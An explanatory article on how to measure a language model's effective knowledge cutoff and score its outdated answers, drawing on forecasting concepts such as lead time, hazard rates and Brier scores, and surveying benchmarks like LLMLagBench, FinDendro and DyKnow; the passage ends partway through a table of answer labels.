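# Scoring the outdated beliefs of AI models whose knowledge stops at a cutoff date

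## Why a frozen model's answers are forecasts

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers train it with software that processes an enormous body of text and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The weights store whatever the model can recall about the world, such as who runs a company or what a tax rule requires. They stop changing when training ends, but people use the model for months or years afterward, while companies replace their chief executives and legislatures amend tax rules.

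A frozen model answers questions about the present using knowledge that stops at its cutoff date. This is usually harmless because most facts are still true. But such an answer is an *implicit forecast* because it assumes something about the months since the cutoff, nearly always that nothing relevant happened. Meteorologists have scored forecasts for more than a century, and much of what they learned also applies to scoring these answers.

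### Cutoff dates and release dates

For many models, the developer publishes a *stated cutoff*, the date at which the training data ends, and releases the model months later. *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024) attributes the delay to the cost of retraining and the need to filter the data for harmful content and misinformation. Its example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, seven months after the model's October 2023 cutoff.

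Recent gaps are of similar length. The specification page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026, and the company began rolling the model out four months later, on September 3 (Deutscher, *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17 (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). The software directory TrustList gives its cutoff as May 18 (*GPT-6.2 Astra*). The cutoff had moved forward only 18 days in the 75 days between releases, so the newer model was further behind the news at release than the older one had been.

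Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a knowledge cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9. The model card (a developer's summary of a model's design and limits) for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026, with a warning that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. The index of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates that card September 2, 2026, when the model was about five or nineteen months out of date, depending on the subject of the question.

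Some developers don't publish a cutoff date for their models. In *How stale is your AI?*, Jozefiak lists published cutoffs for ten of 20 models, in a table he last checked on September 16, 2026. The true count is at least eleven, because the table leaves Gemini 3.8 Flash blank even though its cutoff is published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers do not issue these dates to separate what a model has seen from what it has not, and that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past them. The release date is the only firm upper limit on what the weights contain. Careful work needs a *measured boundary*, the date after which tests show that the model no longer knows dated facts. The next section explains how to run these tests.

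The gap between a model's cutoff and the present is also smallest at release, and each day after that adds another day of events the model can only predict. Anthropic promises to keep Claude Fable 5 available until at least June 9, 2027, more than sixteen months after its cutoff.

### A governor who had left office

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) compares six small models' answers to questions about office-holders, football coaches, chairs and company owners with dated histories from Wikidata, a public database. One of the models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, has a cutoff of September 2022. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it answered Wolf, but the correct answer is Shapiro.

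Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania in September 2022, and Josh Shapiro succeeded him in January 2023. The model's wrong answer, "Tom Wolf", combines an accurate memory that Wolf held the office at the cutoff with an unstated forecast that he would still hold it in 2024. Only the forecast was wrong. The answer would have been true with a date attached ("Tom Wolf, as of September 2022").

It was also a bad forecast given what was known at the time. Pennsylvania's constitution limits a governor to two terms in a row, and Wolf was near the end of his second. An election was scheduled for November 2022, with Shapiro as one of the two main candidates. In September 2022, a well-read person could not have known who would be governor in 2024, but would have known that it wouldn't be Wolf. So some of the errors a cutoff causes are unavoidable, because the news had not happened yet, and others come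 from treating the last known value as permanent when the training text contained reasons to expect a change.

Models often leave the date off their answers. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a small Tamil-language model, reports that the model presents changeable facts as current with neither a date nor a source. Asked who leads the government of Tamil Nadu, the model named a person as the present chief minister and added, unprompted, that the government was doing well. The developers did not check whether the name was correct that day, though it may well have been. Implicit forecasts often come true, so a user who has seen several correct answers has little reason to doubt the next one.

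### Stale answers, recall errors and inventions

Wolf is a *stale answer*, one that was true at the cutoff but became false when the world later changed. Many wrong answers look the same but have a different cause. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the same Llama model answered Tuchel, but the right answer is Luis Enrique. Thomas Tuchel had left the club around the end of 2020, so his name was already wrong at the September 2022 cutoff. That makes it a *recall error*, an answer that was wrong at the cutoff regardless of what has happened since. The club changed coaches again after the cutoff, but that did not cause the model's error.

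Elbadry and colleagues label the Tuchel answer "stale recall" and the Wolf answer "obsolete-current", but under the definitions above, only the Wolf answer is stale. Those definitions depend on whether the answer was still true at the boundary, regardless of how old the name is.

An invention is an answer that was never true. For example, the model named Bilić as the 2026 coach of NK Lokomotiva, a Croatian club whose recorded history contains no coach of that name. Because an invention was already wrong at the boundary, it should be counted with the recall errors when measuring the effects of age. It deserves its own name because it needs a different remedy, as the model had no correct memory to update. Elbadry and colleagues advise caution, since an answer that matches nobody on record may only mean that the record is incomplete or that the matching software missed a variant spelling.

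Llama-2-7B-Chat gave 1,219 wrong answers of these kinds to questions whose answer had changed since its cutoff. Of those, 165 named the holder at the cutoff, as with Wolf. Another 190 named someone who had left earlier, and 864 matched nobody in the recorded history. If nothing had changed after September 2022, the 165 would have been right and the other 1,054 would still have been wrong. Attributing all 1,219 errors to the old cutoff would therefore overstate the number it caused by a factor of more than seven.

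That model is small and dates from 2023. Larger models presumably recall more and invent less, which would raise the stale share. In the same study, Gemma-2-9B, a somewhat larger and later model from Google, did have a higher stale share. About a fifth of its such errors (56 of 262) named the holder at the cutoff, compared with about a seventh for Llama. A model's *staleness loss* is the part of its error that comes from changes after the boundary, and it cannot be determined from a raw error rate alone.

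### Four terms from forecasting

*Lead time* is the time from the measured boundary to the date the question is about. If Llama's boundary is the end of September 2022 and the question is about the end of June 2024, the lead time is 21 months. The date when someone asks the question doesn't affect the lead time. A question asked today about who governed Pennsylvania in 2019 has no lead time, because the answer is in the training data.

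A *persistence forecast* is a prediction that the last known value still applies, such as a weather forecaster's prediction that tomorrow will be like today. If 100 governors were in office at the boundary and 85 of them are still there a year later, a persistence forecast gets 85 right. It takes no skill, only an accurate list from the boundary date, so it is a natural baseline for a model. The model may do worse by getting the list wrong, or better by predicting changes such as Wolf's departure. This comparison is the basis for what forecasters call a skill score, which a later section explains.

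The *hazard rate* is the rate at which facts of a given kind change, per year, among those that have not yet changed. At a constant hazard rate of 0.25 per year, about 78 facts in 100 survive the first year and about 61 survive two. The general rule, which Elbadry and colleagues also use as a baseline, is

probability of a change = 1 − exp(−hazard rate × lead time in years).

Pennsylvania's governorship changed hands three times in the twenty years before September 2022, in 2003, 2011 and 2015, a rate of 0.15 per year. At that rate, the formula gives a 23% chance of a new governor over a lead time of 1.75 years. This is better than assuming no chance, but it is too low because the term limit had made the change almost certain. A constant rate suits football coaches, whom a club can dismiss in any week, better than officials whose terms end on a fixed day.

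The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The proposition that Wolf is governor in mid-2024 is false, so its outcome is 0. Answering "Wolf" without qualification amounts to a probability of 1 and scores (1 − 0)² = 1, the worst possible score. The hazard formula's 77% scores 0.59. A forecaster who knew about the term limit and said 2% would score 0.0004.

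Expressing doubt improves a model's score only when the doubt is warranted. Suppose that a model recalls ten facts correctly, but two of them have since changed. Asserting all ten with certainty gives an average score of 0.20. Assigning each a probability of 80% gives a better average of 0.16, because the eight unchanged facts score 0.04 each and the two changed facts score 0.64 each. The second set of answers uses no extra information about which facts changed. It scores better only because it allows for the usual rate of change, which a bare, undated answer leaves out.

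### A denial, and the case for web search

A model's implicit forecast sometimes contradicts the user. On January 3, 2026, United States forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about the raid. The Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and then denied both the invasion and the capture. The version Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024, so the lead time was about fifteen months.

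A model whose training data stops in September 2024 has no evidence about January 2026. Its weights can support only the claim that Maduro was president at the cutoff. The model's answer instead ruled out the event because its training data contained no report of it, which under Brier scoring amounts to giving a probability of zero to something that had happened. Adding a date does not fix this by itself. Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, correctly said that Maduro was in office "as of late 2025", but it still rejected the question's premise. It suggested that any claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation, which left a user who had just read the news with the impression that it was a hoax.

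ChatGPT and its rivals can often avoid outdated answers by searching the web. When the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, put the same question to ChatGPT on January 5, the system ran a search and returned the right answer. Nobody retrains a large model in two days, so CJR concludes that the fault lay in inconsistent decisions about when to search, and calls it a product defect. Wired had called such outputs expected behaviour. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, since far more coverage was online by the second date and ChatGPT was asked only one question each time. Still, the diagnosis seems right as far as it goes. The old weights produced a wrong answer, which reached the user because the system didn't run a search.

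Models don't search for every question because searching uses computing power and makes the user wait. Software has to decide each time whether the model can answer from its weights alone, and CJR notes that the companies don't disclose how. The decision can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the facts. Perplexity's spokesman told Wired that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud, and CJR takes this to mean that the system devoted fewer resources to answering it. Even a successful search doesn't update the model. As Jozefiak points out, the pages it finds are used only for that answer, and the next conversation starts again from the cutoff.

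Search cannot remove the forecasting problem, because a system that searches selectively must first estimate whether its stored answer is likely to have changed. That estimate should have been easy when the question was about the governor of a state with an election due. When the question was about a sudden military raid, the best clue was the question itself, but ChatGPT replied that the user was wrong.

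## Finding the date at which the model's knowledge stops

Lead time is counted from the measured boundary, so an error in the boundary carries over into every lead time. The boundary could be any of four dates: the developer's stated cutoff, the date the model gives when asked, the date after which it stops claiming to know facts, and the date after which it stops getting them right. These dates fall within about a month of each other for OpenAI's GPT-5 but span two and a half years for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

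### Stated cutoffs

A stated cutoff can mean either of two dates, which Anthropic distinguishes. The *training data cutoff* is the end of the period the training text covers, and the *reliable knowledge cutoff* is the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training data runs through July 2025 but whose reliable knowledge ends in January 2025.

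A model's reliable knowledge cutoff and its training data cutoff are easy to mix up. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists one date per model: August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. According to the April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the Sonnet date is a reliable knowledge cutoff, but the Haiku date is a training data cutoff. The dates on the help page are therefore one month apart, although the two models' cutoffs are six months apart on either definition.

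Even if the cutoff date is correct, a deployed system may have access to later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that such information can appear in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message.

### Asking the model

Asking a model for its cutoff is easy but unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 35 models with the developers' stated dates and with its own test results. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, but OpenAI states July 2024 and the tests indicated September 2023. xAI's Grok-4 gave a date in late 2023, about a year too early. Llama-3.3-70B gave December 2023, which matches Meta's stated cutoff but is later than the tests support.

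In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) studied a related question by asking small open models what year it is. After its main training, OLMo2-1B gave answers that averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording of the prompt. After fine-tuning, which is further training on example instructions and responses, it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the fine-tuning examples, it answered 2223. A system prompt could also change the answer. A version trained to expect a system prompt repeated the year given there exactly in 94.6% of 351 trials. If cutoff dates work the same way, the date a model gives reflects its fine-tuning examples and instructions, so a match with the stated cutoff is weak evidence about its knowledge.

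The same researchers found a sign of the date that is harder to overwrite. They gave each model the opening "In 2019 there", with the year varied, and checked whether it predicted a past-tense verb next ("was") or a present or future one ("is", "will"). The year at which models switched from past to present or future was within 0.85 years, on average, of the end of the training data for 13 models that had not been fine-tuned. System prompts moved the switch to the target year in under 2% of trials. The method is a usable rough check on an open model, but it is too coarse for lead times in months. A version that estimates the month was five years off for one model.

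### Perplexity over dated documents

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, made an early attempt to infer a cutoff from a model's behaviour. They used *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each successive token (a word or part of a word). A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Lower values mean the text is more familiar.

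The researchers took 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages and collected a monthly version of each from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the opening of each version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values, and averaged the rest by month. The month with the lowest average is the model's *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia.

For models trained on the Pile, a public text collection, perplexity was lowest for March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the collection. The RedPajama model's perplexity was lowest for mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023. The researchers searched the public training data for the reason and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Recent crawls of the web contain many old copies of pages, and the software that removes duplicates had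 missed copies with small differences. As Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) points out, nobody can run this check on a model whose training data is secret.

van Adrichem and colleagues compared perplexity dates with the end of the training data for their 13 models. Every perplexity date was too early, by 2.71 years on average. Part of that gap comes from a difference in what the methods measure. Perplexity finds the version of a page that the model resembles most, and a model can resemble the Wikipedia of 2019 while knowing who won an election in 2022. If it repeats a 2019 fact that newer pages in its training data had corrected, that is a recall error. Perplexity is therefore better at explaining such errors than at fixing the start of lead time. It also requires the model's token probabilities, which outsiders often cannot get for commercial models.

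### Change points in answers about the news

Testing a model with questions about dated events requires access only to its answers. For LLMLagBench, Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them. They removed questions that a model could answer without having seen the news, such as one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, and kept 1,713, or about seven per week. One of the remaining questions was on what date the actor Adan Canto died.

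Each model answers every question or writes "I don't know". A second model scores each answer against the reference from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters on a sample of 500. The researchers then put the scores in order of event date and run an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) to find *change points*, the dates at which the average score shifts. PELT cuts the sequence into segments so that the scores in each are close to that segment's average. Each cut adds a fixed penalty, so the algorithm makes one only where the improvement outweighs the penalty, and the researchers don't have to choose the number of cuts in advance.

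GPT-OSS-120B has one change point, in September 2023, where its average score falls from 0.72 to 0.19. Many models have two change points. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, averages 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterward. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the two boundaries may reflect separate phases of training, with a full update up to early 2023 and a less complete one after it.

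There are two reasons to doubt that explanation of the earlier date. First, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 29% of the questions before February 2023 and 47% in the middle period. If refusals score zero, as the scoring rules imply, its average on the questions it answered is about 1.75 in both periods, so the whole drop comes from extra refusals. Those could reflect less knowledge or only more cautious fine-tuning. Second, at least thirteen models from nine developers have a change point in February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have finished a training phase at the same time. The models may share a source of web text that becomes sparser around then, or the questions may become harder. Harder questions can't be the whole explanation, because Grok-4 kept a high average until late 2024.

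The final drop is more convincing because Claude Sonnet 4's score falls almost to zero in December 2024, one month before its stated cutoff, and refusals rise to 95%. The last change point is the better date from which to measure lead time. Any earlier change point suggests that the model's knowledge may be patchy between the two dates.

### FinDendro: knowledge and claims on the same facts

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures what models know and what they claim to know about the same set of facts. Its benchmark, FinDendro, is for researchers who test a model's financial forecasts on past data and need to be sure that the model has not already seen the results.

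The dataset contains 2,226 dated US facts from January 1999 to September 2026, each scored against its first published value. Of these, 1,353 are monthly economic figures such as inflation and unemployment, 540 are month-end share prices of large companies, and 333 are interest-rate outcomes at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Just over half date from 2021 or later, when the models' knowledge probably stopped.

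Each fact produces four separate prompts. For US inflation in June 2023, they are:

1. A plain question with four possible values: 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%.
2. A request to recall the figure. Each value now appears twice, once with a statement that the model knows it and once as a best guess by a model that does not.
3. A request to predict the figure. Each value again appears twice, as an outcome already known or as a prediction.
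4. The same request to predict, preceded by an instruction to assume that today is May 31, 2023, and to answer as of that date.

The plain question measures knowledge. Qian and colleagues score it on 1,340 of the facts, leaving out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing would score about 27%. The measured boundary is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above

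threshold = chance + ½ × (earlier accuracy − chance),

where earlier accuracy is the model's own level in 2015–2020. A model that scored 80% in those years has a threshold of 53.5%. Claims end in the last quarter in which the share of "I know" answers to the recall prompt stays above half its 2015–2020 level.

The researchers tested six general models. The four larger ones date from 2024 and 2025, and gave these results:

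| Model | Stated cutoff | Date the model gives | Claims end | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sept 2024 | Oct 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | none | July 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Q2 2023 | Q1 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Q1 2023 | Q2 2021 |

Llama's knowledge of these facts ends ten quarters before its stated cutoff. For seven of those quarters, it still often chose "I know" even though its accuracy was close to chance.

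The two smaller general models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, answered correctly on only 36% and 37% of the facts, although their responses claimed knowledge of about 70%. Qian and colleagues also tried three families of small models trained only on text from before fixed dates: TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT. These should be ideal for checking the method because their true cutoffs are known, but all eleven versions scored between 25% and 30% both before and after their cutoffs, with no drop. The method has not yet passed a test against a model with a strictly controlled cutoff, and it can't locate a boundary for a model that never learned the facts.

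### What a claim of knowledge is worth

GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. Its claims were informative, since it was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know, but it was also right on 61% of those it said it did not know. For example, when asked to recall Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, it chose the option for not knowing but gave a best guess of $55.51, the exact price.

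The gap between how often a model claims to know a fact and how often it gets the fact right depends heavily on the subject. GPT-5 picked the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know it 5% of the time, while the two rates were much closer on Federal Reserve decisions. A person who half-remembers a price might also pick it out of four options without saying "I know". Even so, a model's claims can't be used to find the boundary, or to select questions whose answers it hasn't seen. When GPT-5 said it didn't know a fact, it still got 75% of the answers right up to its measured boundary, compared with 33% after it.

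Telling a model to answer as of a past date doesn't help either. The instruction cut GPT-5's claims of already knowing the outcome from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero, and its accuracy stayed at 41%. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose instead, from 37% to 46%, but its accuracy also barely changed. An evaluator therefore can't measure how a model performs at a lead time of two years by telling a newer model to forget the last two years.

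### How much the date depends on the rule

FinDendro's midpoint is a convention. When Qian and colleagues set the thresholds a third of the way up instead of halfway, the boundaries of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 moved by at most one quarter. Llama's claims still extended six or seven quarters past the end of its knowledge, but for GPT-4o that gap grew from one quarter to six. Even lower thresholds gave unstable dates because they were so close to chance that random variation could decide the result.

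The number of facts explains why some models are more sensitive than others. Two quarters contain only about 60 controlled facts, so a measured accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. If a model's earlier accuracy was 80%, it has to drop by more than 26 points to cross the model's threshold, which is unlikely to happen by chance, but if it was 50%, a drop of 11.5 points is enough, and chance variation in one half-year could move the boundary. FinDendro gives single quarters without a margin of error, and its date for Llama should be treated with more caution than its date for GPT-5.

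In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) uses a different rule. Jia gives each model only a past date and asks how the market turned out, 20 times for each month. The boundary is the last month in which the model offers an outcome in more than 10% of the attempts. Models whose answers are no better than chance get no boundary. For the twelve that qualified, the boundaries ran from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven of these models had official cutoffs. Five of their boundaries were earlier than the official cutoff, by up to eight months, one matched it, and one was a month later. Varying the threshold between 5% and 20% moved nine of the twelve boundaries by no more than a month, but moved one by as much as nine months. This rule mainly tracks how often a model offers an answer, with accuracy as a check, so it falls somewhere between FinDendro's claims date and its knowledge date.

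Jia also shows that using one calendar cutoff for every model can mislabel months that a model remembers as months after its cutoff. In a separate test, a model had to work out the date of an economic report from its figures alone. It named the right year in 11 of 16 cases from the months labelled as after the cutoff, but nine of the 17 months in that window fell within the model's measured memory. In the months after the model's own boundary, it was right in three of eight cases.

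### One model, several boundaries

The three tests give very different knowledge cutoffs for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models. FinDendro, which requires precise financial values, gives mid-2021 for Llama-3.3-70B. LLMLagBench, which covers prominent news, gives a last change point in September 2023. HindsightBench, which requires only a direction, gives December 2023 for the closely related Llama-3.1-70B. Some of the spread comes from the tests' different rules, but a model may also plausibly retain a headline or a general trend from a period whose exact figures it never learned.

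For a question about the end of June 2024, the lead time is then 36 months, about ten months or six months. At the rate of 0.15 changes per year found earlier for Pennsylvania's governors, the chance that the answer has changed is 36%, 12% or 7%, respectively. The best boundary depends on the question. A question about a governor is most like the news questions, so the ten-month figure suits it best.

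The subject of the questions also matters within a single test. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, split evenly among economic policy, industries, market movements and individual assets. The researchers first test whether accuracy falls at all, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. They then fit a line that is flat, slopes down and is flat again, and take the first month on the lower level as the boundary. Finally, they redraw the questions at random 1,000 times, repeat the procedure each time and report the range that holds the middle 90% of the dates.

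For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, the overall boundary is June 2026, which matches its stated cutoff. By subject, the boundary is March 2026 for market movements, June for industries and August for economic policy. Individual assets show no detectable decline. The fitted curve starts to decline in October 2025, so a midpoint rule like FinDendro's would put the overall boundary about four months earlier, around February 2026.

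The boundary for GPT-6 Astra is June 2026, two months after OpenAI's stated cutoff. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it is four months after the stated cutoff, and for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, it matches the stated cutoff of March 2026. Some dates are much more certain than others. Astra's boundary fell within a month of June 2026 in all 1,000 repetitions. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, the best estimate is December 2025, but the range runs from February 2025 to January 2026.

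Li and colleagues also tested whether the later questions were harder, a check that would help settle the doubt about February 2023 in LLMLagBench. They gave the same questions to four older models, released before the months in question, whose training data could not have included the answers. Between the first and last four months of the test period, Astra's accuracy fell by 50 percentage points and the older models' by only four, so harder questions explain very little of Astra's drop. Gemini's accuracy fell by ten points, only six more than the older models'.

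### A procedure

These studies support the following way of setting the boundary:

1. Write questions about dated, unpredictable facts in the subject area that the evaluation will cover. Spread them over every month from at least a year before the stated cutoff up to the model's release. Turn off web search, which Jia found on by default in several recent services, and keep later information out of the system prompt.
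2. Require an answer to every question, or record refusals separately, so that caution doesn't pass for ignorance.
3. Give the same questions to an older model whose training ended before the period begins. If its accuracy falls in the same months, the questions have become harder.
4. Choose the rule for the boundary before looking at the results, then apply it to each subject area separately. Where accuracy never rises clearly above chance or never falls, report that there is no measurable boundary.
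5. Repeat the calculation with resampled questions and with at least one other threshold, and report the range of dates alongside the best estimate.
6. State which date lead time is counted from, and carry the range through. Claude Haiku 5.5's overall boundary has a range of March to July 2026, so a question about the end of November 2026 has a lead time of four to eight months, with a best estimate of five. For a question about economic policy, counted from that subject's own boundary in August, the best estimate is three.

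An evaluator who can't run such a test can still count from the stated cutoff if they label the results that way. The time since the model's release is then the minimum lead time.

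## Choosing dated questions and putting them to the model

An evaluator who has measured a model's boundary can calculate the lead time of any dated question. Which facts the questions cover and how the prompt treats time can each change the same model's score by tens of percentage points.

### Facts with start and end dates

Wikidata records a fact as a subject, a property and a value, such as Cristiano Ronaldo, "member of sports team" and Al-Nassr. Volunteers can attach start and end dates to each value, and old values stay on record. Ronaldo's list includes Real Madrid (2009–2018), Juventus (2018–2021), Manchester United (2021–2022) and Al-Nassr (from 2023). An evaluator can use such a list to write a question about any date and look up the right answer and the answers that used to be right.

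In *DyKnow*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024) asked 24 models undated, present-tense questions about 130 facts, covering national leaders, athletes' teams and the heads of companies and other organisations. They compared the answers with Wikidata as it stood on December 18, 2023. They marked an answer correct if it was current, outdated if Wikidata listed it but it was no longer true, and irrelevant if Wikidata didn't list it. GPT-4 did best, with 80% correct, 13% outdated and 7% irrelevant. The "outdated" label ignores the model's cutoff, so it covers both answers that were still true at the cutoff and recall errors.

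Each question had three wordings, and a fact counted as correct if any wording produced the right answer. Averaging over the wordings barely changes GPT-4's score (77%), but it lowers the score of the basic version of Llama-3 from 57% to 37%. A user normally asks a question once, so the average is the better measure.

*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) puts an exact date in the question, as in "Who served as the CEO of Apple on 1 January 1998?" An exact date gives an exact lead time. Most models did slightly better when the question gave the whole term of office instead, here September 1997 to August 2011 (GPT-4o scored 76% instead of 72%). But in questions about dates after the boundary, the end date of the term would reveal that the person left.

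Elbadry and colleagues asked about whole years and kept only those in which one person held the role throughout. This gives every question a single right answer, but it removes every year with a handover, a problem that asking about exact dates avoids. Liz Truss, who was Britain's prime minister for seven weeks in 2022, could never be the right answer. The rule also removes the most questions about the facts that change most often, which are the most important ones for a study of ageing.

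The record itself needs checking. Zhu and colleagues found that Wikidata's dates for athletes were often wrong, especially for players on loan, and corrected them using a sports statistics site. An audit in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that roughly 75% of its questions about company headquarters relied on out-of-date entries. For example, Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, although Roku had moved to San Jose in 2019. An error like this makes a changed fact look unchanged, so an up-to-date model is marked wrong. A sensible precaution is to check a random sample of each kind of fact against primary sources and drop the kinds with many errors.

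An evaluator can find changes in bulk with *WiDiff* (2026), an open-source tool that extracts Wikidata's complete edit history into a database. An edit's date shows when a volunteer changed the record, which may be long after the fact itself changed. Some edits are mistakes or vandalism. WiDiff identifies an edit as reverted if a later one restores the old value within four weeks.

### Sampling by kind and by rate of change

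Models answer questions about some kinds of fact much more accurately than others. When Zhu and colleagues gave the full term in the question, average accuracy was 80% for heads of state, 56% for companies, 43% for athletes and 26% for other organisations. An overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. In DyKnow, 78 of the 130 facts are about countries, which probably raises the models' scores. A better design would include enough questions of each kind to report a separate score for each.

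Within each kind, the sample should cover fast-changing and slow-changing facts. The evaluator can group facts by hazard rate, using only changes recorded before the boundary. Including later changes would sort the facts by the outcome the test is meant to measure. Some facts have no earlier change on record, as was true of 8% of the questions Elbadry and colleagues used to test this kind of estimate. These facts get an estimated rate of zero, so the formula predicts that they will never change. Giving them the average rate for their kind is safer.

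The list of subjects should also date from the cutoff. DyKnow uses the top 30 athletes of 2023, some of whom may have become famous through a transfer after an older model's cutoff. The 2023 list would then include more changes from after the cutoff than a list made at the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues chose their four kinds of fact partly because the holders change often. That gives them plenty of changes to study, but the share of outdated answers they found doesn't carry over to facts in general.

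### Unchanged facts and the bias from leaving them out

News reports are a convenient source of questions, but they mostly cover things that have changed. In the earlier example of 100 governors, a model that repeats the list from the boundary date still gets 85 names right a year later. If the test covers only the 15 offices that changed hands, the same model scores zero. Questions about changes are useful for finding the boundary, because a model can answer correctly about an unchanged office without any newer information, but they don't measure how often users get wrong answers.

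An evaluator can still oversample changed facts, as long as the final score corrects for it:

accuracy = share changed × accuracy on changed facts + share unchanged × accuracy on unchanged facts.

Suppose a test has 100 questions about changed facts and 100 about unchanged ones, and the model gets 10% of the first group and 90% of the second right. The raw average is 50%. Weighting the two scores by the true shares, 15% changed and 85% unchanged, gives an accuracy of 78%.

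Unchanged facts also work as controls. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tests models on an administrative reform in Vietnam, which reduced the country's 63 provinces to 34 on July 1, 2025. It gives models old addresses and asks which province each place is in. When the question included a date after the reform, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 named the new province more often. But they also began to assign places whose province had kept its name to a neighbouring province, and their accuracy on these controls fell by 18 to 21 percentage points. Some of their apparent knowledge of the reform may have been a general tendency to answer that things had changed, which a test without controls would not have revealed.

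A question shouldn't reveal that there was a change. MiniMax-M3 never named the right new province when asked plainly, but it did so 43% of the time when the question mentioned the reform that merged provinces. Phan and Nguyen think it was guessing which neighbour the old province had merged with. "Who replaced Tom Wolf?" has the same flaw because it reveals that Wolf has left office.

One event can also change many facts at once, which makes a sample look larger than it is. The 80 changed places in Phan and Nguyen's main test came from only 24 old provinces, and places from the same province share the same right answer. The effective sample size is therefore closer to 24, and a model that makes no errors on the 80 could still have a true error rate as high as 14%. The same problem arises when an election replaces forty ministers in a day. Margins of error should come from resampling whole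 events instead of single questions.

### Weighting by what users ask

None of these data sets weights its questions by how often people ask them. The weighted score is

overall accuracy = sum over kinds of (share of users' questions × accuracy on that kind).

The EvolveBench averages above combine to an overall average of 51% when weighted equally. The overall average is 71% for a service whose users ask about heads of state 70% of the time, companies 20%, and athletes and other organisations 5% each.

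Weighting makes the result less precise. With those weights, a test of 400 questions, 100 of each kind, is about as precise as a simple random sample of 187, assuming similar accuracy across kinds. It is better to know the weights first and write more questions of the common kinds.

A company can estimate the weights by sorting a random sample of its users' questions. Outsiders rarely have that data, so they should publish the score for each kind of question and let readers apply their own weights. Weighting by kind probably still understates the harm from ageing, because people are likely to ask about an office more often just after its holder changes, as they did about Venezuela's president in January 2026. Unlike a list of offices, a sample of real questions from the test period would capture this increase.

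### Five labels for the answers

Elbadry and colleagues compare each answer with the full list of past holders and the model's cutoff. They use five labels:

- *Stable-correct*: the fact hasn't changed since the cutoff, and the answer is right.
- *Anachronism*: the fact hasn't changed since the cutoff, but the model names someone who had left before then.
- *Stale recall*: the fact has changed since the cutoff, and the model names someone who had already left before the cutoff.
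- *Obsolete-current*: the fact has changed since the cutoff, and the model names the holder at the cutoff.
- *Confabulation*: the fact has changed since the cutoff, and the model's answer matches nobody on record.

In their example, A coached a team until 2020, B coached it from 2020 to 2023, and C has coached it since then. D never coached it. The question is who coaches the team in 2026.

| Answer | Model with a 2022 cutoff | Model with a 2024 cutoff |
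|---|---|---|
| A | Stale recall | Anachronism |
| B | Obsolete-current | Anachronism |
| C | Correct, but outside the five labels | Stable-correct |
| D | Confabulation | Wrong, but outside the five labels |

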